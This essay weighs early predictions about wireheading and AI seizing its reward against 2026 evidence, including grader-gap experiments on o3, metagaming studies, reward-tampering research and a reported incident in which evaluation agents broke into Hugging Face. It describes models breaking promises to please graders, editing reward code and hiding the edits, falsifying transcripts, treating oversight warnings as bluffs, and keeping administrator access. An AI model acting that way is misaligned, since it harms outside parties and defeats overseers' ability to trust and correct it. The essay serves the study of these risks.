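In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that trained models generally don't seek reward itself. On this view, reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot's recent decisions more likely in similar situations. While the robot tidies, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens habits related to them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because its training hasn't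 reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button.

The robot might even avoid the button because, as Yudkowsky had argued, it would judge the outcome by its present goals, and by those goals it would be bad to become a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Turner added a reason to expect ordinary training to give a machine goals like these in the first place.

Turner used evolution to answer the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim. Selection also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training selects equally for wanting to get reward, to reach that place and to reach red things.

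Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner thought their conditions were hopelessly unrealistic. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent never explores enough for the guarantee to hold.

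Turner denied only that trained agents would be "reward optimizers", which reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, and a later note limits it further to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that score well. Turner still expected agents to develop weaker, secondary desires for reward. He agreed that AIXI would wirehead, but knew of no real training method that leads to anything like AIXI.

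By Turner's definition, most hacking of coding tests is poor evidence that a model wants reward, since a model that writes the expected answers into its program may only be trying to pass the tests. Turner's follow-up makes this point in its title, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. One commenter cited an AI that was supposed to speed up a program and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. This looks more like wireheading, though the AI may still have been pursuing the stated task of getting a low time.

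Turner noted in the original essay that he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model, and this qualification now looks more important than it did in 2022. The robot learns about rubbish before it learns about its button, but a language model learns about rewards, graders and tests from its pretraining text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that knowledge from the start. Turner later accepted this point but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a model that mainly seeks reward.

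Turner also acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward. If an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, its knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes, while working out what will earn reward helps with both tasks. Developers now train models on a very broad range of tasks.

### Cohen's magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They studied an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from its observations.

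Michael Cohen explained the idea with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be, so the designers have no trouble measuring what they want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

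The agent still has to learn what its reward depends on. It might be how good the world is, or it might be the digits in front of the camera. Both explanations normally fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose the agent holds up a card with a 1 on it while the box shows 0.5. It receives a reward of 1, which fits the explanation about digits and contradicts the one about the world. No experiment can contradict the explanation about digits and support the other, because the agent always receives the number the camera reads. Cohen and colleagues concluded that such an agent can never distinguish the number from what it represents, and so has an incentive to interfere with how people provide its reward.

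For this to happen, the agent must learn how its world works, take the explanation about digits seriously, and be able to get between the box and the camera. It must also choose its actions to maximise the reward it predicts. Cohen defends the first condition by arguing that nobody has a program for the real world to give the agent.

Turner and Cohen disagree about the last condition. Cohen's agent picks the action it predicts will bring the most reward, whereas Turner's robot does what past rewards have reinforced. Both arguments can be correct about the machines they describe, so the question is whether a trained language model is more like Cohen's agent or Turner's robot.

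### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a way to test this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "grader" broadly, to include a monitor that watches a model after release.

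A reward-seeker and a model that pursues its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Stating the new belief in the prompt works badly because models suspect a trick. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Another model said it should choose the user because graders would reward that.

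The researchers therefore changed the belief through training. They had a language model write thousands of papers, news articles and memos from an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code. They then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents describe only what the grader prefers, never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

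One such belief is not enough to show that a model seeks reward, because a model that starts writing list comprehensions might have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions.

The researchers dealt with this by adding an opposing authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the reverse. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f*, such as comprehensions, while the opposing authority *D* prefers the alternative, ¬*f*, such as ordinary loops. A second copy learns the opposite about both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap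 as

grader gap = rate of *f* when (*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − rate of *f* when (*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the opposing authority has a negative gap.

A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for many results the researchers compare log-odds instead. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the gap becomes

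Δ = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)).

On this scale, the difference between 50% and 60% is 0.41, and the difference between 98% and 99% is 0.70.

### What happened as o3 trained

The researchers tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops at them. They also added a fourth authority, a fictional EU law that a coding model had little reason to care about. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies to cover every combination of the three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

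Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones, no matter which other authority it conflicted with. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, for example between users and the leadership, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain in the other two, which included the most realistic programming exercises.

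The flat results for the other pairs don't rule out that o3 always preferred the grader and later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better. In that case, the grader gaps would grow, while the gap between two authorities it favored equally would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none could adequately explain the rise.

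A model loses nothing by using the quotation marks its grader likes, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its coding task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

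| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would run tests and fail an honest answer, and made the promise intending to break it. A second test, in which the model faced a penalty unless it falsified a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

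Even before the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, as though it had assumed all along that graders reward finished tasks. Its behaviour changed only when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. This is worrying, because honesty that depends on this belief may disappear once the model believes that nobody is grading honesty.

### Does the method measure reward-seeking?

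To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result also means that the method can miss a preference that developers have only weakly instilled.

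A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests by editing the test files. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's staff had also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalised the hacking more than Kimi did. The documents didn't mention either model's tricks, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

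Reward-seeking and reward hacking can still occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker with a sound grader may also do everything its developers want. For example, successful hacks remained very rare during the part of o3's training in which its attention to graders grew.

The method has other weaknesses. Training on the documents may change a model in unintended ways, and models sometimes fail to recall the documents during a complicated task. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that the training failed. The trend over time comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

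The definition also counts as reward-seeking both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use that approval to protect some other goal. The early writers considered this distinction essential. Both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader has power over them.

### Reasoning about watchers and scoreboards

Four months earlier, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) had studied the written reasoning from the same o3 run. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it was given, such as hidden tests or someone who might read its answer.

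Metagaming increased during training, in tests of both safety and engineering skill. In one test it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed was there, and began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

But more metagaming did not consistently lead to worse behaviour. In one test, a model fills in a private survey about its future powers and then has to give a safety board a copy. The model reasoned more and more about what the test might reward, but its rate of misaligned answers ended close to where it started.

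Later safety training also had mixed effects. Between the last checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in the test about falsifying reports, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But on impossible coding tasks, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose too. Even the improvement in the first test is hard to interpret, because the model may have adopted better motives or just stopped writing about its grader.

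Evidence from other models suggests the second explanation is possible. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

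A follow-up, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), reduces the conflict to a choice between odd and even numbers. The user asks for one kind, and a stray block of text hints that a grader rewards the other. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It did not follow the hint when the block described a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward, so it wasn't just copying any suggestion it found. It also decoded a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

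Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. It also did so after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. In one such case, it decided that the warning was probably a bluff.

### Goals that resemble reward

A model that follows its grader this closely may still want something other than reward. Mallen (2026) argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several similar kinds of AI equally plausible. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the whole episode. Another AI might want each action to earn as much reinforcement as possible. A third might want to influence how the released model behaves, even if that means giving up reward now.

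In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm reinforces an action at time *t* according to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ determines how much later rewards count. A language model usually gets a single reward at the end. If γ is 1, every action then has the same return, which is the reward for the whole episode. An AI that cares about the episode and one that cares only about its current action would therefore behave identically in training. Mallen thinks the second might be safer, because an AI could hardly take over the world in one action.

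*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the idea that training strengthens any motive that leads to rewarded behaviour. A schemer with some distant goal can score as well as a reward-seeker, because it needs a high score to survive training and gain influence. So can a model with a mixture of narrow motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing a reward model in conversation. The reward alone isn't enough to determine which of these motives a model has. Mallen and Shlegeris add that pretraining shapes models heavily and that models never try many of the hacks open to them, so training doesn't necessarily produce the motive that would score best.

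"Reward" can also refer to more than one number. An AI might seek a high number in the log files or a high value for the number that the training algorithm uses. Editing the logs won't strengthen that behaviour, because the algorithm doesn't use the edited figure. Training would favour seeking the logged number only while the AI had to earn it without tampering. Omohundro's chess robot values the number in its register. If its training depends on a separate count of wins, editing the register won't strengthen that behaviour either.

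The grader gap is evidence against a narrow habit of passing tests. Such a habit wouldn't make a model switch quotation marks after reading about a grader's preferences, so o3 had probably learned something more general. But the gap doesn't rule out a schemer or an AI that wanted influence, since either would also have a reason to follow the grader.

Mallen suggests using "honest tests" to distinguish AIs that care only about their current reward from those that want influence. Developers would truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting. The first kind of AI should set its reward to the maximum, while the second should refuse so that the developers still release it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and the o3 checkpoint that dismissed a warning as a bluff might not.

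People discussing the toy environment disagreed about this. One argued that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would fall for such an obvious hint, since a schemer would avoid giving itself away. Another replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted it to cheat. It had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to think such a small offence would have serious consequences. The reply seems to me only partly right, because it shows why the test can't rule out a schemer but gives no reason to think o3 was one.

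### Which early prediction fits better?

The o3 results modestly favour the prediction that a capable system trained on reward will come to seek the reward, rather than something outside itself.

The best evidence that the model sought reward is how the late checkpoint behaved when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In about nine runs out of ten, it kept its promise and so gave up the tool it needed for the task, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Yudkowsky guessed that AIs bred on tests would want above all to solve the problem in front of them, but such a model should have broken the promise whatever it believed the grader rewarded. The trend also weakens Turner's case, because ordinary training on many tasks made the model care more about graders in general.

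This is still a long way from wireheading. In the grader-gap experiments, the model could please the grader only through what it did in the task, such as its coding style or its honesty. The honesty test came close to the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer, because the late checkpoint usually left the task undone when it believed the grader preferred honesty. But the model could not set its own reward in any of these experiments. Cohen's agent would put a card in front of the camera, whereas o3 tried to produce what it thought the grader would score highly.

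It is also unclear how far the result applies to finished models. gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 points before anyone trained it to hack, but Kimi K2.5 favoured it by only 2. The o3 checkpoints also do not show whether greater capability increases reward-seeking, because the later ones were both more capable and trained with more reinforcement learning.

This evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's conditional claim. A machine that actually has a goal in the outside world may well protect its measurements, and none of these experiments tested such a machine. The evidence counts against relying on reinforcement learning to produce one.

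## Did they predict that AI would seize control of its reward, and has any tried?

In the grader-gap experiments, o3 could get high scores from its grader but had no way to take it over. Several early writers expected a powerful enough AI to take over whatever rewards it, though they disagreed about what it would do next. In the passive version of this prediction, the machine rewards itself and stops working, like the one in Bostrom's 1997 post that loses interest in physics. Its owners can switch off the useless machine and try another design. Wireheading endangers the public only in the active version, where the machine takes control of the reward channel, including any people in it, and defends it against everyone else.

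### AIXI and its reward button

Six years before Ring and Orseau's paper, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward channel, after which its users could no longer train it through that channel. He made the argument in a mailing-list post, apparently from January 2005, cited in a wiki entry on the delusion box (Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen, 2013). This argument doesn't imply that AIXI would hurt anyone, but by 2012 Yudkowsky was saying that it would kill its users and seize its reward button. A reference page by Yudkowsky (2015) still lists seizing control of a reward signal among the problems that AIXI illustrates.

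Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, had discussed the problem in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in a passage that Hibbard later cited when he gave up his own proposal. Hutter thought that a very intelligent agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening its trainers, and that any successful AI would cause this problem. If the reward instead reflected how well the agent was surviving, AIXI might hack its own feedback directly. Hutter expected it to resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs.

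The comparison with drugs is weak because drugs damage people's health and judgement, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward seeker replaces only its reward and can still watch for threats. An AI would have no reason to resist raising its reward if it could still look after itself.

Yudkowsky also wrote in 2012 that Hutter had come to agree that AIXI would kill its users. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions. He did later co-write *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that makes the much weaker claim that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward.

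Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagined a far more capable version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo working out that something outside the game assigns its reward. It then learns to communicate through its moves and gets people to reward it constantly. Russell blamed the standard design, in which the machine maximises the reward signal itself. He wanted machines to treat the signal as information about the true reward, so that a machine would gain nothing by seizing the signal and would lose information. His proposal is close to Dewey's for value learners and has a similar weakness, since the machine still has to find out which signals it can trust.

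### Why would it need more than the button?

The prediction that an AI would seize control of its reward assumes more than that the AI wants reward and can fake it. The AI must also care about reward far into the future, doubt that the reward will continue unless it acts, and have enough power to secure it.

Suppose an AI already receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, but after each step there is a 1% chance that someone cuts off the reward for good. Its expected total reward is 100. If it instead spent one step, without reward, building defences that reduce the risk to 0.1%, its expected total would be about 990. An AI that cares only about its next five steps wouldn't build the defences, because it expects a total of 4.9 without them and about 4.0 with them. An AI that was certain nobody would interfere would have no reason to build them, however far ahead it looked. And if people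 would notice the work and immediately switch the AI off, it would do better to wait.

A critic on a forum asked why a machine that could have bliss immediately would first make elaborate plans to take over the world. A planner of this kind would do so because it counts future reward as well as present reward, and has no human-like impatience unless its designers build it in. Some researchers have proposed building it in. Yudkowsky recalled that Hutter once suggested a version of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. It would sit in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. The agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cares only about reward within its current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent has nothing to gain from influencing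 the world outside. *Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve among the possible remedies.

Bostrom argues that doubt can lead an AI to turn most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense, which he calls infrastructure profusion. Even a modest goal can lead to this. In MIRI's example, an AI keeps checking its 1,000 paperclips because it always values another check slightly more than doing nothing. A wireheaded AI's remaining doubt is whether its reward will stay at the maximum.

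This argument assumes that the AI loses nothing it cares about by making extra effort. If its goal also included a small penalty for the energy it used, it would stop checking once the gain in certainty was worth less than the penalty. Some readers who discussed the chapter online made a similar point about people, who settle for a good enough answer and move on to the next problem. That is a fair objection to treating endless expansion as the normal result of having a goal, but it doesn't apply to a machine whose only goal is reward.

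The active prediction starts with an AI that already wants reward and treats control over people only as a means to get it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition with it, but the active prediction doesn't depend on that idea.

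### Could a hackable reward make AI safer?

In 2019, people on an AI forum discussed the opposite idea, that a reward an AI can easily hack might make it safer. They reasoned that an AI has to become superintelligent through training, so one that wireheads by finding an easy way to fake its reward will stop improving while it is still fairly weak. On this view, researchers who protect the rewards of today's systems might be making things worse by removing the easy hacks that would have stopped a dangerous system early.

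One objection to treating reward hacking as a safety valve was the prediction that AI would seize control of its reward. An AI that had hacked its reward might want to protect the hacked signal from its operators, and the surest way would be to take over everything. The defender's best answer is that a weak AI couldn't do this. But if the AI does nothing to protect itself, its builders will switch it off and try another design. They want a machine that does useful work, so they will close the easy loopholes whether or not safety researchers help them. Reward hacking would then work as a safety valve only until those loopholes were closed.

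Another participant suggested that an AI could avoid having to defend its reward by altering its own expectations so that it predicted its survival with certainty. The reply was that an AI can judge this change by its current expectations, just as Yudkowsky's AI judges a full success counter by its current goals. By those expectations, the change would not improve its real chances of survival.

The idea is right about the timing, since a system that learns to hack its reward while it is weak is much less dangerous than one that learns when it is strong. But it assumes that hacking stops a system from improving. Language models have learned to game many of their training tasks and still kept improving at others, because a hack that works on one task usually earns no reward on another.

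### Editing the reward code in 2024

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) is the best-known early experiment on language models that tamper with their reward, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to ticking off checklist items it hadn't completed. They then put it in a new setting where it could edit what appeared to be the code that calculated its own reward.

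The model edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests to hide the change. A comparison model that had not been through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

The comparison suggests that a model that learns milder forms of gaming can go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to tamper. But the researchers had designed the series to encourage this, and it still happened very rarely. The model also made no attempt to keep control once it had raised its reward, although the seven cover-ups were a small step toward doing so. By 2025, during ordinary tests, o3 was replacing the function that graded its work without having been trained on such a series.

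### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. A model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Most of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes as a research prototype, which the company never planned to release and has since deactivated. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

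The agents messaged one another through the internal software service that OpenAI had repaired days earlier. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

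Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. To prepare and carry out the attack, they also used a user's account on another company's service and a computing environment that someone else had rented. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

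The tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's developers think 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those agents discussed on the board. This fits Taylor and colleagues' expectation that agents would be more inclined to fake their results when honest work was very difficult. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

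The instructions said that only the intended flaw counted, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so confusion about the rules was not the main cause. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

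### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

The early reports described an attempt to steal the answers. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test this way. OpenAI's technical report in August still says the agents were looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues, who published the same day as that report, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

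The difference matters for the prediction that AI would seize control of its reward, because a student who studies the marking machine may be preparing to interfere with it, while one who steals the exam paper leaves the marking alone.

Wijk and colleagues have the better explanation, mainly because the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained improperly, so instead of simply submitting the flag, they looked for ways to make an improper success look legitimate. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, others to falsify the record of their actions, and others to interfere with the scoring itself. They hoped that other agents' test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them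 how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had never set up the check they suspected, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30. But most had several motives, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or private records. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

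The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying. It had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the period they could study, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as July 7 to 13. Nearly all of their transcripts are from those dates.

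### How closely does the incident match the prediction?

| Active prediction | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The AI targets whatever delivers its reward | Agents tried to understand, deceive or interfere with an automated scorer |
| Outsiders suffer because they are in the way or have something useful | Agents broke into a company that had no part in the test |
| The AI acts for the sake of its own reward | Many agents helped others, sometimes at the cost of their own score |
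| It waits until nobody can stop it | Agents acted while OpenAI could still end every run |
| It holds its reward at the maximum and defends it | Agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13 |

The target and the harm to outsiders match the predictions well. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which had done nothing to them, because they thought it held information about their scorer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected people to get hurt this way, by an AI that isn't hostile to them but can use something they have. The scale was far smaller than in either writer's scenarios.

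The cooperation fits much less well, because an agent that wants only its own reward should let others take the risks. Some experiments on the scorer or the target program could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, yet agents with little time left volunteered for them so that others could learn from the result. Coordinators pressured reluctant agents, and one told an agent to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Many volunteers, however, believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose, and one agent called off its experiment because it might spoil a score it expected to get. But agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride.

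An AI that wanted high scores for every copy of itself would have reason to help the others. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, and they kept doing so with agents they were never supposed to meet. OpenAI thinks the message boards began this way.

The timing doesn't fit Bostrom's account either. His reward-driven AI behaves well until it is too strong to stop, while these agents wrote their plans openly in their reasoning and attacked a company that could lock them out, and did. They did try to conceal some things. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify part of one, although every case Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious small test. Nearly all of this concealment was meant to fool the automated check they imagined. The agents seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people,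 and the clearest examples involved the organisations they were attacking, such as a misleading description on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

Training offers a more ordinary explanation for much of the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time, and received a reward. Similar attempts became more common during one of the prototype's training runs. An agent trained this way may attack whatever prevents it from finishing a task, without wanting reward for its own sake.

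OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software from its products. This suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the setting, but it is weaker evidence that the agents have no dangerous goal. An agent that cared about its grader might also behave better in a setting that resembled a closely watched product.

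### Has any AI sought lasting control of its reward?

Wijk and colleagues report no evidence that agents tried to keep control of their reward. The agents were trying to pass a test that scores each of them once, and a run normally ends when the agent submits its answer. After that, the agent has no further reward to protect, so the long horizon that the active prediction requires was missing. In this respect, the agents were more like Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which has to reach its goal only once, than like their reward seeker.

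Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably stopped them. The attack then slowed. When Hugging Face later revoked the remaining agents' access, they did little to resist. One decided to wait for a service to recover, and another told the board that its stolen credential no longer worked.

They did seek lasting control of other things. The agents that took administrator control of the internal software service before it crashed in early July also created a permanent account there. By July 13 a later group had administrator access again. Axios describes a separate test in which another internal model used material left by earlier agents to make itself a new administrator credential. Agents also passed notes and tools on to later agents. The agent that started the main message board gave its research to a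 newcomer with the same task and far more time left, and the newcomer then directed much of the work on fooling the scorer.

Control of a software service could become a means to control of reward, but the two are different. In July, agents aimed to use the service to swap their target programs for easier ones, and an AI that kept such access through many rounds of training might influence its scores for a long time. The independent evidence also stops too early to rule out that agents tried to control their reward. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to study the period from July 13 to 19, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

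## How much credit do the early writers deserve?

No AI has yet been in a position to take lasting control of its reward, so the most alarming predictions about wireheading have had no real test, but some of the other claims have. The table scores ten claims against the evidence up to late 2026. The verdict is "untested" where a claim's condition doesn't yet hold or nobody knows whether it does.

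| Claim | Author and year | Condition | Does it hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines exploit flawed scores | Campbell, Wiener and many others, by 1976 | Something is trying to raise the score | Yes | Too general to score |
| A superintelligence that wants pleasure turns it on directly and ignores its task | Bostrom, *Superintelligences' motivation*, 1997 | Full knowledge and control of itself | No | Untested |
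| An AI protects its measurements from corruption | Omohundro, 2008 | A goal in the outside world, correctly represented | Unknown | Untested |
| Controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence | Yudkowsky, 2010, praising someone else's remark | None | n/a | Contradicted |
| A reward seeker fakes its reward | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Perfect planning, and enough confidence that faking is possible | No | Untested |
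| An AI knows what its designers meant and does something else | Bostrom, 2014 | It can represent their wishes | Yes | Partly borne out |
| A reward-driven AI behaves well, then seizes its reward and defends it | Bostrom, 2014 | Reward is its final goal and nobody can stop it | No | Untested |
| Reward hacking becomes more common | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Agents and environments grow more complex | Yes | Partly borne out |
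| A better learner finds loopholes that a weaker one misses | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | The score has a well-hidden flaw | Yes | Borne out |
| A learner hides the flaws in its objective | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | It wants to keep the objective and knows that its programmers would repair it | Unknown | Untested |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Bostrom's claim about knowing and disobeying is only partly borne out because o3 planned hacks that it recognised as contrary to the user's intention, but GPT-5 usually stopped cheating when it could ask for help. Amodei and colleagues get the same verdict because reports of reward hacking have multiplied, but some newer models cheat less than older ones when they have the chance. The condition on Omohundro's claim comes from his chess robot example and does not appear in his abstract. Readers who judge him by the abstract, and count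 a test's grader as one of the agent's own measurements, would call the claim contradicted.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake because half the claims are untested and some were much riskier to make than others. The only claim that the evidence clearly supports dates from 2016, when researchers had already seen programs win video games through glitches. The only clear failure is a remark that Yudkowsky praised in passing.

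### How much should a success count?

A correct prediction supports a view only to the extent that rival views made the result less likely. Bayes' theorem expresses this as a calculation. For a view *V* and a finding *E*,

odds of *V* after *E* = odds of *V* before *E* × P(*E* if *V* is right) / P(*E* if *V* is wrong).

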